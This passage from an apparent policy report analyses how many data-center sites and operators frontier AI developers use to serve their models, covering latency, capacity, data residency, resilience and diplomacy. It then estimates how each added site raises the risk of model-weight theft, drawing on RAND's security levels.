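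Only tokens and a little bookkeeping have to pass between the two models, so several research groups have put the draft model near the user and left the large model in the cloud. This saves round trips compared with splitting the layers, because each trip now yields several tokens. Lyu and colleagues work out when it pays. If the draft model makes *k* guesses and the large model accepts each one with probability *a* (provided that it accepted those before), a round produces on average

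1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*ᵏ tokens.

With five guesses and an acceptance rate of 85 percent, that is 4.15 tokens. Suppose that the draft model needs 10 milliseconds per guess and the large model 50 milliseconds per pass. A round then takes 100 milliseconds if the models are side by side. If the draft model is near the user, it takes 100 milliseconds plus the round trip. Some systems save time by drafting the next batch of guesses while the last one is in transit, an approach called pipelining. The formulas give these speeds, in tokens per second:

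| Arrangement | 20 ms round trip | 80 ms | 200 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Draft model beside the large model | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Draft model near the user | 35 | 23 | 14 |
| Draft model near the user, with perfect pipelining | 59 | 32 | 17 |

At a round trip of 200 milliseconds, the draft model near the user makes the service slower than having no draft model. In this example, it stops helping at 108 milliseconds, or 134 if the large model accepts 90 percent of guesses. Pipelining beats a draft model beside the large model only if the round trip takes less time than drafting a batch, which is 50 milliseconds here. Users in the same part of the continent meet that condition, but distance isn't a problem for them anyway.

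A remote draft model helps less when the main model is faster, because there is less waiting to save. Kimi K3 generates 118 tokens a second, or one about every 8.5 milliseconds. With 85 percent acceptance, K3 with a remote draft model would be slower than K3 alone at any round trip above 48 milliseconds, even if drafting took no time.

Published results often look better than this because they leave out a comparison with a draft model running beside the large one. Lyu and colleagues surveyed eight systems of this kind and found that only two had been tested against that setup. One lost its advantage at 50 milliseconds and the other at 60.

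*SpecRelay* (2026), from researchers at Georgia Tech and Apple, is the strongest attempt to get around the problem. The user's machine keeps sending batches of guesses without waiting for the large model to check the earlier ones. It builds each batch on the assumption that the large model will accept the one before. To hedge, it prepares three likely continuations at each join between batches. If an assumption fails, the cloud discards the batches that depended on it before running the large model on them.

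This goes further than the pipelining in Lyu and colleagues' formulas. In tests with a draft model of 1.7 billion parameters and a large model of 14 billion, SpecRelay was up to 50 percent faster than an earlier system with a remote draft model. But on a mixed set of questions, its speed still fell from about 61 tokens a second with no added delay to 32 with 200 milliseconds and 18 with 500. A draft model in the cloud would not have slowed down, since its guesses never leave the data center.

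SpecRelay can also answer some questions without the cloud. For each question, a small program estimates whether the model on the user's machine can answer it alone and how long each option would take on the current connection. With 250 milliseconds of added delay, SpecRelay sent only 47 percent of the mixed questions to the cloud, matched the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter model and finished almost twice as fast as the earlier system. But that larger model is still small, and it got about 80 percent of the questions right. Customers presumably pay for a frontier model to answer the questions that a laptop model gets wrong, so the share answered locally would probably be lower. On another benchmark, SpecRelay sent more than 90 percent of the questions to the cloud.

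The better reason to move the draft model is to save chips. Under Lyu and colleagues' assumptions, moving the drafting out of the cloud in the example above would let the same machines serve twice as many users at the same speed, as long as there are enough users to fill the gaps while guesses are in transit. Martin and Dogar tested a version of this between data centers, with the large model in Northern Virginia, a draft model elsewhere, and a spare draft model in Virginia for when remote guesses would arrive too late. With the second data center about 15 milliseconds away, they moved over half of the drafting out of Virginia and the answers came slightly faster. With the draft model on the west coast, 70 milliseconds away, most of the benefit disappeared and some answers took longer.

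Running the small drafting model elsewhere might help a company with a few secure sites and too few chips in them, because only the small model's weights would have to leave. But some newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3, have drafting built in and need little extra computation for it, so there is less work to move. For a closed model, only the developer could set this up, because the companies' interfaces generally don't let customers submit guesses for checking.

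### Why the cached prompt can matter more than the distance

When chips read a prompt, they produce a large set of intermediate results, called the KV cache, which they use to write the answer. If the next request begins with the same text, a replica that still has those results can skip rereading it. Requests very often repeat earlier text, because each new message in a chat normally includes the whole conversation so far, and each step of an agent includes all the earlier steps.

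A distant replica that has the conversation stored can often answer sooner than a nearby one that has to reread it. A trip across the world takes about 200 milliseconds. At the speed Xia and colleagues give for their small model, that is enough time to read about 340 tokens, which is less than a page of text. Rereading a conversation of 10,000 tokens would take six seconds. The chips that serve frontier models are much faster, but even at 20 times the speed, rereading that conversation would take about 300 milliseconds, and rereading an agent's history of 100,000 tokens would take three seconds.

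*GORGO* (2026) notes that existing methods for distributing requests may consider how busy a replica is or what it has cached, but not the network delay between regions, which ranges from about 10 milliseconds to a second. It proposes a method that weighs all three.

Xia and colleagues built SkyLB, a system that handles this trade-off. Each region has a load balancer, a server that receives requests and assigns them to replicas. It keeps a request in the region if any replica there has room, favouring the one whose cache holds the longest matching piece of the prompt. If they are all full, it forwards the request to another region that has room, again favouring the best match. Having a load balancer in each region avoids detours such as sending a request from Singapore to a load balancer in the US and then back to a replica in Asia.

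In tests with up to 12 replicas of the small Llama model in the US, Europe and Asia, SkyLB handled 1.12 to 2.06 times as many requests as existing systems, with 1.74 to 6.30 times lower latency. Better caching probably explains only part of the latency gain, because most of those systems used a single load balancer in the US.

Their analysis of real chat logs is more useful for deciding how many sites to have. Requests from the same user shared 2.5 to 7.6 times more text than requests from different users, while requests from different regions shared almost none. So a conversation loses little if the company handles it far from the user, as long as it stays at the site where it started. If it moves partway through, the chips at the new site have to process the whole conversation again.

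In the logs, each region's traffic also varied with the time of day, by a factor of 2.9 in the steadiest region and 33 in the most uneven, while the combined traffic of five regions varied by a factor of only 1.3. Xia and colleagues estimate that buying enough chips for the combined peak, instead of for each region's own peak, would cut costs by 40.5 percent. SkyLB gets some of this saving by passing requests between regions that all hold the weights. A company that served the whole world from one large site would have the steadier combined traffic without passing requests between regions, and each conversation's cache would already be at that site.

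## What besides latency pushes companies to serve from many sites?

With three sites, in Virginia, Paris and Tokyo, every other region in Microsoft's network figures would be within 160 milliseconds of at least one of them, so latency explains only a few of the 32 regions where customers can call GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies also spread their models because chips are scarce, some customers have to keep data in their own country, any site can fail, and governments want data centers on their own soil. These pressures require very different numbers of sites.

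### How many sites the chips would fill

AWS describes cross-region inference mainly as a way to find spare chips. If a company could choose the biggest sites, how many would it need to get enough chips?

The industry measures computing capacity by the electrical power the equipment draws. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Epoch AI is less certain of the figure for Anthropic, about 1.4 gigawatts, because it comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors.

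Serving customers takes only part of this power. OpenAI spent about half of its 2025 compute budget on research and development, which leaves roughly 0.95 gigawatts for running its models if power divides the same way as money. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending at $2.7 billion for inference and $4.1 billion for training, so inference took about 40 percent, or 0.56 gigawatts on the same assumption. The largest AI data center running in September 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 946 megawatts by Epoch AI's count. A site of that size could have handled all of Anthropic's serving at the end of 2025 and roughly all of OpenAI's.

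Both companies have grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites third-party forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts for each by the end of 2026. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reports a lower estimate for Anthropic, 3 to 4 gigawatts, from the OpenAI memo.

The share of Anthropic's compute spending that goes to serving has meanwhile fallen. Its S-1, the document a company files before first selling shares to the US public, reports compute costs of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* attributes $2.38 billion of that to paying customers and at most $640 million to free users, together about a third. The rest went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

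The minimum number of sites is the total power, times the share that serves customers, divided by the power of the largest site, rounded up:

| Company, end of 2026 | Total power | Share for serving | Power for serving | Sites the size of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5–6 GW | 50% | 2.5–3.0 GW | 3–4 |
| Anthropic, third-party forecasts | 5–6 GW | 34% | 1.7–2.0 GW | 2–3 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI's estimate | 3–4 GW | 34% | 1.0–1.4 GW | 2 |

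Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on machines that OpenAI's figures probably leave out. Epoch AI estimates that these machines could be a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet, which would raise the minimum number of sites for OpenAI's models to four or five.

This assumes that a company can get the world's largest sites and use them only for serving. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* gives about 295 megawatts for the site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI would need 9 to 11 sites of that size for its own serving. But the power figures cover every model that a company offers, so serving only its most capable model would take fewer sites.

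The minimum number of sites should rise only slowly. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year. The forecasts for OpenAI and Anthropic imply growth of 2.5 to 3 times in 2026. If both trends continued and the share used for serving stayed the same, the number of record-size sites needed would grow by about 10 to 30 percent a year.

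### Why companies end up with more landlords

Companies take chips where they can find them. Anthropic's filing describes a "compute-constrained environment" in which customers want more than the company can supply. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays more per unit for short-term compute when demand exceeds its plans. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues point out that selling through a cloud such as Bedrock also gives a developer extra capacity without an expensive multi-year contract, although each unit costs more.

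Epoch AI reports that cloud partners own virtually all of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. In 2025, Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google. Its filing now lists large commitments to several other companies:

| Company supplying the machines | Anthropic's commitment | Runs until |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 |
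| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 |

CoreWeave also became a supplier in April 2026. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI's older Memphis site) and part of Colossus 2.

OpenAI has also added suppliers. In February 2026, it announced a partnership with Amazon and a $50 billion investment from the company (OpenAI (2026), *Scaling AI for everyone*). In November, TensorWave, a cloud company that rents out AMD's chips, agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts over six years (Dina (2026), *TensorWave OpenAI deal*).

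A contract doesn't prove that the supplier's buildings will hold a finished model's weights, since the developer might use the buildings only for training or research. But Anthropic runs its capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads," so it could serve Claude from any of these sites. Some sites may also involve a third company. Either side can cancel $34.9 billion of the Lambda deal if Lambda doesn't secure a lease on the facility in time, so Lambda would be a tenant.

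The SpaceXAI contract is the easiest to leave, with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. SpaceXAI also develops Grok, which competes with Claude, so if Anthropic leaves, it will want to be sure that no copy of its weights remains on the machines it gives back.

Anthropic may eventually depend less on other companies' data centers, because it also plans to set up its own (Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). For now, the chip shortage probably leads companies to use more operators than their computing needs require. A company that needs the capacity of three giant sites may have to assemble it from dozens of smaller ones with six or seven owners.

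### Which laws really require a local copy

Data residency is a commitment to keep data inside a territory. It can apply to storage, processing or both. A company can store a customer's prompts and answers in Mumbai while running the model in Ohio. But if the law or the customer's contract also requires processing in India, the model has to run there, so its weights have to be there too.

Many privacy laws restrict transfers without requiring local processing. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets companies send personal data abroad if the European Commission has found the destination's protection adequate, or if they use other safeguards, such as contract clauses the Commission has approved. The Commission's finding for the United States covers companies that join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, so a German company can often lawfully send a prompt with personal data to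 a model in Virginia. It may still prefer a model hosted in Europe because that saves paperwork and protects it if a court strikes down the framework, as the EU's top court did with the previous two.

| Rule | What it requires | Does the model have to run in the territory? |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Safeguards for personal data that leaves Europe | No |
| France: SecNumCloud, a security certification that the state requires for some sensitive data | Storage and processing in the EU, by a provider with limited non-European ownership | Yes, anywhere in the EU |
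| India: Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 | No transfers to countries that the government restricts | Generally no |
| India: central bank's 2018 order on payment data | Storage only in India; companies may process payments abroad if they then delete the foreign copy | Not necessarily |
| UAE: 2019 health data law | Storage and processing in the UAE, with some exceptions | Usually yes |

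Even where a rule requires local processing, one site can sometimes serve a large area. Personal data moves freely within the EU, so a single site there can satisfy the GDPR for all 27 member states, and a second can provide a backup. A national government may require secret or sensitive work to be processed on its own territory, but that is a much smaller market.

India is a good test because AWS sells frontier models there in two ways. AWS's *Access Anthropic Claude models in India on Amazon Bedrock* describes how customers in Mumbai and Hyderabad can use Claude Opus 4.6 and two smaller Claude models through global routing, with no promise that processing will stay in India. AWS evidently expects customers to buy this service anyway. For GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, AWS promises processing within India for "customers with regulatory requirements of in-country inferencing," and lists financial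 services, healthcare and the public sector among the intended users. AWS doesn't name the regulations in its announcement, and companies sometimes apply a stricter policy than the law requires.

Dickens shows that customers in the UAE can call GPT-5.6 only through the global profile, so a Dubai hospital whose records must stay in the country couldn't safely put them in a prompt. An advertising agency with no such requirement could still use the service.

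Strict data residency rules therefore require a copy of the weights in each territory where they apply, but only for the customers they cover. Companies often need two copies in a territory, because a customer who can't send data abroad also can't use a foreign backup. AWS's Indian service and its cloud for the US government both have two regions.

### What "sovereign" offers promise

Data residency rules govern where data is stored, but a foreign government can still put pressure on the company. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that an American provider controls, even if the provider stores it in Europe. European governments also worry that a US order could cut off their access to an American provider's service.

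Cloud companies have responded with "sovereign" offers, which can mean several promises. The weakest is that data will stay in the region, and a stronger one is that only local staff will run the service. AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026, with infrastructure separate from its other regions and operations staff who live in the EU. Amazon still owns it, so European customers have to trust that its legal and technical separation would withstand an order from US authorities.

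Other offers put a local company in charge. S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls, runs Google's cloud technology in France and has the SecNumCloud certification. This arrangement meets more of a government's concerns, but it creates a harder problem for the developer of a closed model. If the model runs on the local company's machines, an operator the developer doesn't control holds the weights, and the promise to keep foreigners out limits how far American staff can inspect them.

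Sovereign offers increase the number of operators as well as sites. One European sovereign site might be enough for several governments, but if each wants a national operator, the number of operators grows with each country.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centers in the UAE in retaliation for US and Israeli strikes on Iran. 404 Media counted about 60 AWS services down in the region. AWS at first reported only that "objects" had hit a building and caused sparks and fire, but it attributed the damage to drones the next day, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Drones hit two facilities in the UAE directly, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it too.

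The drone strikes on Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain damaged the buildings and cut their power, and in some cases the water used to fight the fires caused more damage, according to Fortune (2026). Businesses, banks and government bodies depended on the affected services (The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026)). AWS expected recovery to take a long time because of the physical damage (Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026)).

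An AWS region is made up of separate groups of data centers, called availability zones, that are meant to back each other up. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the attack took out two of the three zones in the UAE and impaired one in Bahrain. Customers who had spread their systems over several zones in the UAE had prepared for a fire or a power cut, but not for losing most of the region at once.

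TeleGeography notes that customers are responsible for their own remote backups, so a company could move its traffic to another region only if it had already copied its data and software there. Switching was even harder for customers who had to keep their data in the UAE, because Amazon has only one region in the country.

An AI model is easier to move than a bank's database because a replica keeps little customer-specific data, apart from the cached text of recent conversations, which another replica can process again. Any site with the weights and free chips can take over, and Bedrock's global profile already chooses between regions this way. The profile protects against the loss of a destination region but may not help if the source region fails, so the customer's software should be able to contact a second source region.

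### Spare sites

To keep serving after losing a site, a company needs spare chips as well as a second copy of the weights. Suppose a model runs at *n* equal sites and the company wants to handle its full traffic after losing any one of them. It needs *n*/(*n* − 1) times as many chips as the traffic requires, which is 100 percent extra with two sites, 50 percent with three, 33 percent with four and 11 percent with ten. Adding sites reduces the share of spare chips needed, but most of the reduction comes early. Going from two sites to four cuts it by 67 percentage points, and going from four to ten cuts it by only another 22.

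OpenAI and Anthropic may not need to buy much spare capacity, since half or more of their compute goes to work other than serving customers. A company that lost a serving site could pause some research and use those chips for customers until the site recovered. This works only if the contracts and chips allow it, and Anthropic, which uses four kinds of chip, would need a version of its software for each.

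A spare site doesn't have to hold a usable copy of the weights all the time. The company could send them when needed, which takes only minutes over a fast connection, or store an encrypted copy at the spare site and keep the key elsewhere. Either method adds a short interruption and would need practice, but it would leave fewer places where a thief could find readable weights on an ordinary day.

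Resilience therefore justifies two or three sites that are far apart, preferably with different power grids and different risks of war, rather than several buildings in one city. One argument for more sites is that an enemy would have to attack only a few targets if there were very few, and Help Net Security points out that frontier data centers have fixed, known locations. The Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, draws an estimated 751 megawatts. If Anthropic served every customer from there, one successful attack could stop Claude worldwide. A third or fourth site greatly reduces this danger, but a copy in a country at greater risk of attack does little for users elsewhere.

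### Data centers as diplomacy

Some sites exist partly because governments want them. In May 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate UAE with the Abu Dhabi company G42 and several American and Japanese partners. They plan a one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi, inside a larger campus that the American and Emirati governments hope will reach five gigawatts. OpenAI said the project could provide computing capacity within 2,000 miles and reach up to half the world's population.

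That claim looks like an overestimate. The circle includes most of India, Pakistan and the Middle East, but leaves out China, Southeast Asia and most of Europe and Africa, so the share is probably closer to a third. In any case, people inside the circle don't need a model hosted in Abu Dhabi to get an acceptable answer from a chatbot.

In October 2025, G42 said that construction was progressing and that the first 200 megawatts were on track for 2026. About a month after the March strikes, Iran threatened the $30 billion project, but the threatened attack did not happen. The first phase alone would be a large serving site. By Epoch AI's power figures, 200 megawatts could run about 90,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, enough to load about 11,000 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3. At a full gigawatt, the site would be slightly larger than Colossus 2 was in September 2026.

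Stargate UAE could therefore help with capacity as well as diplomacy, but neither purpose requires OpenAI to put its best model there. The UAE gets jobs, investment and influence from the data center whichever models it runs, and OpenAI could use the chips for smaller models. Whether OpenAI runs its best model there will depend more on what it has promised its partners than on the size of the data center.

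The US government wants more arrangements of this kind. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a program to export "full-stack" AI packages. Groups of companies propose a package of chips, data center equipment, cloud services, models, security measures and applications for particular countries, and they have to explain who will build, own and operate the data centers. The order doesn't require frontier model weights to go abroad, and a package could include access to a model that runs in the United States. But a buyer paying for a national data center may well expect the best model to run in it.

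Diplomacy is the hardest of these pressures to limit. Companies need a handful of very large sites for capacity, and one site can serve as a backup for users on several continents, but a data center in one country does little for another country's prestige. Agreements with ten governments could mean ten more sites, even if chips in three or four places could answer every request.

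## How much does each additional site add to the risk of theft?

The risk from an extra site depends on how thieves are likely to get in. Adding ten national data centers would give a thief ten more buildings to break into and ten more sets of technicians to bribe. The new sites would be much less help to a thief who plans to steal an engineer's password, because that password might give access to the weights however many sites the company has.

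### Which attacks depend on the number of sites

RAND's 2024 report groups its 38 attack vectors by technique. Sorting them by what makes them more likely is more useful here, although several could go in more than one row:

| The risk grows with | Attacks |
|---|---|
| The number of sites | Break-ins, tampering with machines on site, bribed local technicians, planted devices, seizure by soldiers |
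| The number of operators | Dishonest cloud administrators, attacks through the cloud company's suppliers, government orders and secret deals |
| Neither, for the most part | Flaws in the serving software, stolen developer passwords, malicious code in shared software packages, imitation through customer accounts |

A thief can steal data without carrying anything out of the building. RAND explains that someone with brief access to a machine can install a device that records passwords or sends data out later, which is why encryption alone doesn't stop this kind of attack. A USB cable with a hidden chip for remote control costs as little as $180. Anyone who can enter the room could install such a device, including cleaners and repair staff. At the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, attackers posing as overnight janitors installed devices that recorded keystrokes, hoping to steal hundreds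 of millions of pounds.

Every site needs its own cleaners, electricians and cooling engineers, so the risk from people with physical access grows with each building. The risk from hardware tampering depends less clearly on the number of sites. A technician who alters a server inside the building affects only that site, but if somebody alters a batch of equipment at the factory, it may go to every site the company has.

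A new operator brings its own administrators and suppliers. In 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ got into Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, through one of Okta's suppliers, and from there into 366 companies. A government can also order an operator to hand over data, or pay for secret access. RAND's experts estimated that a top state's highest-priority operation would have more than an 80 percent chance of getting such approved access at an average technology company with basic security. How Anthropic's security policy applies to these sites also depends partly on how a developer should treat the cloud company's executives.

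Some risks that look specific to one site can also affect an operator's other sites. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that an attacker who takes over the management plane may be able to spread through a whole cluster of chips. The management plane is the set of control systems that start machines, assign work and update their built-in software. The report covers training data centers, but clusters that serve customers need similar control systems, and an operator may manage many sites through the same ones.

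On a rough count, 19 of the 38 vectors fall mostly in the last row, though a new operator with its own passwords and software makes some of those attacks easier too. Every site normally runs the same serving software, so a flaw in it exposes the weights everywhere. RAND cites flaws in Ray, a program that many leading AI companies use, which let attackers compromise models and steal computing time to mine cryptocurrency. Stolen credentials pose the same problem. In the LastPass breach, attackers used an old flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer to record the employee's password, then used it to get into the company's sensitive files. Running fewer data centers would not have prevented either attack.

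### What RAND recommends about copies

RAND gives advice on where to keep weights at each of its five security levels:

| Level | Advice on copies |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Keep the weights mainly, but not necessarily only, with standard cloud providers |
| SL2 | Keep them on servers, never on laptops. Gather all copies into a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access, and prevent stray copies or search for them regularly |
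| SL3 | Keep them in "a small number of centrally managed locations." Several people, including a key executive, must approve each new full copy |
| SL4 | Several protected setups may each hold a copy, but each must be physically separate from the outside world except for a few controlled connections |
| SL5 | Keep every copy in a completely isolated network, or in special tamper-proof hardware that would still have to be developed |

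RAND advises centralizing copies of the weights starting at SL2, and calls this "a critical component" because many other protections depend on it. For example, a company can't log access to a copy it has forgotten about. At SL3, only 20 people should be able to make full copies.

None of the levels sets a maximum number of sites. The SL3 rules give "setting up a new data center" as an example of a reason to approve another copy. The meaning of "location" is also unclear, because RAND's examples are copies for training, research and production, which are purposes rather than buildings. A company with thirty serving sites could argue that they form one centrally managed location, but the advice would then do almost nothing to prevent physical theft.

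The stricter requirements for each building limit the number of sites more than the advice on copies does. A new region with a large cloud provider automatically meets RAND's physical security requirement for SL2, which calls for guards and controlled entry. At SL3, the developer has to guard the premises itself or hire a high-end security service, rather than rely on the building's owner. Patrols should take place about every hour. At SL4, the developer's machines need at least a room of their own, and RAND doubted that a standard cloud service could meet all the requirements. An additional ordinary cloud region may therefore be secure enough against opportunistic hackers but not against a criminal syndicate or an intelligence agency.

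RAND's experts also estimated the chance that attackers could exploit a less secure extra copy of the weights at a company with only basic security. They put it at 40 to 60 percent for a criminal syndicate or an insider, and at more than 80 percent for a leading intelligence agency.

### A simple model

Suppose that a company has *N* sites, and that each has the same chance *p* of losing the weights in a given year through an attack on that site. The company also has a yearly chance *q* of losing them through a weakness that all the sites share, such as a stolen developer password. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is

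1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ᴺ.

The first bracket is the chance that no shared weakness leads to a theft, and the second, raised to the power *N*, is the chance that every site gets through the year safely. The figures below are illustrative, with a shared risk of 5 percent:

| Sites | Yearly risk of theft if *p* = 1% | Yearly risk of theft if *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 5.3% |
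| 10 | 14.1% | 5.9% |
| 30 | 29.7% | 7.8% |

Each extra site adds slightly less than *p*. When a company goes from three sites to four, its yearly risk rises by 0.92 percentage points if *p* is 1 percent, and by less than a tenth of a point if *p* is 0.1 percent.

Site-specific risk overtakes shared risk at roughly *q*/*p* sites, which is about 5 sites in the first case and about 50 in the second. With fewer sites, a company gains more from protecting its passwords and software than from closing sites. With 30 sites and a *p* of 1 percent, halving the shared risk only cuts the total from 29.7 to 27.9 percent. Making every site ten times as secure cuts it to 7.8 percent, the same as closing 27 of the 30 sites.

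These are yearly figures, and a model may stay valuable for longer than a year. With a *p* of 1 percent, the risk of theft over three years would be 22 percent for three sites and 65 percent for thirty.

The formula can also include operators. Suppose that each operator adds a 2 percent risk of its own, for example through a dishonest administrator, and that *p* is 0.1 percent. The total risk is then 7.8 percent for ten sites with one operator, 15 percent for ten sites spread over five operators, and 9.7 percent for thirty sites with one operator. On these numbers, a developer that needs more capacity would add less risk by using twenty more sites from its existing cloud provider than by bringing in four new providers.

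### Weak sites and thin budgets

The model treats every site as equally secure, but real sites differ, and an average *p* would hide how much each one adds to the risk. Suppose that 29 sites have a *p* of 0.1 percent and one badly run site has a *p* of 5 percent. With the same shared risk of 5 percent, the total risk is 12.3 percent. Closing the bad site would cut it to 7.7 percent, while closing ten of the good ones would cut it only to 11.4 percent.

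A weak site matters even more when an attacker can choose which site to attack. Suppose an attack has a 20 percent chance of success at one of ten sites and 1 percent at the others. An attacker who picks a site at random succeeds 2.9 percent of the time, but one who finds the weak site first succeeds 20 percent of the time. The more sites a company has, the more likely it is that at least one has a serious mistake in its setup. If each site independently has a 5 percent chance of such a mistake, the chance that at least one site has one is 14 percent with three sites and 79 percent with thirty.

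The risk an additional site adds depends on whether the attacker has the resources to compare sites. For a standard operation by a leading intelligence agency, RAND assumes up to 100 people, a year of work and $10 million. For a top state's highest priorities, it assumes up to 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion. An operation of that size could examine thirty sites and choose the least secure. An industrial spy with money for a single attempt gains nothing from one more site that is as secure as the rest.

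The formula overstates the risk in one respect, because it leaves out the warning that a failed attack gives. If guards at one site catch an intruder, the company can check its other sites for the same kind of attack.

The assumption that the sites' risks are independent is also doubtful. Thirty sites may all use the same model of lock or the same guard company, and an attacker who finds a way past the lock at one site may be able to get past it at the others.

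Adding sites can also make the existing ones less secure. A company that divides a fixed security budget among thirty sites instead of three has a tenth as much to spend on each. If that made theft ten times as likely at each site, *p* would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent and the total risk from 5.3 to 29.7 percent, compared with 7.8 percent if *p* stayed the same.

That is probably too harsh, since a company pays for much of its security software and testing only once, and more sites may bring in more revenue to pay for guards. But it is harder to find more skilled people. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for a security team of about 100, at least ten of whom have real-world experience with state-level hacking. Ten such people could closely monitor three sites, but not thirty.

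### Shared buildings

The next site a company adds may well be less secure than its existing ones, because it may be in a colocation building, where several companies keep their servers under one roof and rely on the same electricity supply, cooling equipment and network lines. More than nine in ten of the world's public data centers are of this kind, but they hold only about a fifth of computing capacity, according to *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026), so these buildings are mostly small. A company can avoid them fairly easily if it wants three very large sites, but it may have little choice but to use them if it wants a site in every country.

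Shah and Feldman warn that an American company's machines could be inches from those of a Chinese tenant who is subject to Beijing's intelligence laws. Short-term local contractors often do the routine maintenance, including constant server swaps. A tenant or technician with regular access could get past the keycard doors, cameras and access logs, then plant surveillance equipment or replace parts with altered ones. Flaws in graphics chips, management systems and the software that divides a machine among customers also sometimes let one tenant see into another's systems.

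A spy could also steal information without touching the machines. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes attackers who measure hardware's electromagnetic signals or power use to work out secrets such as encryption keys, and says today's AI hardware is probably poorly protected against this. RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with $3,000 worth of equipment. Many experts think such signals leak data too slowly to reveal a whole set of weights, but a thief who has the key may be able to decrypt a copy of the weights taken some other way. The Foundation for American Innovation found that existing data center standards rarely require enough protection against these leaks, except for classified work.

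All this makes a shared building a plausible place to steal weights, but it is little evidence of how often such thefts happen. Shah and Feldman begin with a Chinese-owned facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming, which US officials shut down in 2024 as a precaution because they feared surveillance. The Chicago data facility that thieves repeatedly broke into was a colocation site, but they took ordinary server equipment.

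The risk a site adds also depends heavily on the precautions inside the building. Renting a locked room in a shared building is much safer than renting a rack beside a stranger's, and RAND already rules out sharing machines with other organizations at SL3. Hardware that keeps the weights encrypted whenever they are outside the chip would reduce the risk further if it works as intended.

### Sites abroad

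Shah and Feldman think that tampering is possible anywhere but much easier overseas, away from American rules and oversight. IAPS calls AI data centers outside the West "especially vulnerable" and expects companies to build many of them there because of shortages of energy and permits. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* adds local politics as a reason to build abroad. Some American counties have already stopped approving new data centers and some states are considering it, while other countries are trying to attract them.

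Extra sites abroad may therefore be less secure on average than those at home, which would raise *p* as *N* grows. The effect varies a lot by country, though. A site in Paris carries less risk than one in a country where soldiers might enter the building.

The warnings are also written from an American or Western point of view. An Indian or Brazilian developer might reasonably worry about a site in Virginia, since American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to RAND's account of leaked documents. The governments that pose a risk to any developer include those of the countries where the weights are kept and those with legal power over the operators.

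### Would a few sites make better targets?

If a company kept its best model in three places, spy agencies would know where to concentrate their people and money. A determined state can get into even a well-guarded site, as the Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz enrichment plant showed. According to reports that RAND cites, the planners set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant with a USB device, and they attacked five suppliers first.

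Stealing weights from a site isolated from the internet would be harder in one respect than the Stuxnet attack. The Stuxnet attackers only had to get a small program in, while a thief has to get a terabyte or more out. But isolation is rarely perfect. One expert told RAND that networks for secret government information, which are supposed to have no connection to the internet, make unintended contact with it about 300 times a year.

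Under this model, three sites with a *p* of 1 percent are about as risky as thirty with a *p* of 0.1 percent. So if a company cut its sites from thirty to three, theft would have to become ten times as likely at each remaining site before the company was worse off. More determined attackers could raise the risk that much if the company spent nothing extra on protection. A company that moved its guards and specialists to the three remaining sites would probably come out ahead.

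Having many sites also doesn't hide the weights very well. Cloud companies publish the names of many of the regions where a model runs.

### How thieves have taken secrets so far

Most well-known thefts of company secrets didn't involve breaking into a data center, which is an argument against worrying about the number of sites. In Operation Aurora, attackers sent targeted fake messages to employees to steal trade secrets from Google and other American companies. Lapsus$, a group whose members included teenagers, tricked its way into Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung. Other thefts relied on insiders, such as Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola software engineer whom a US court sentenced to four years in prison for stealing trade secrets.

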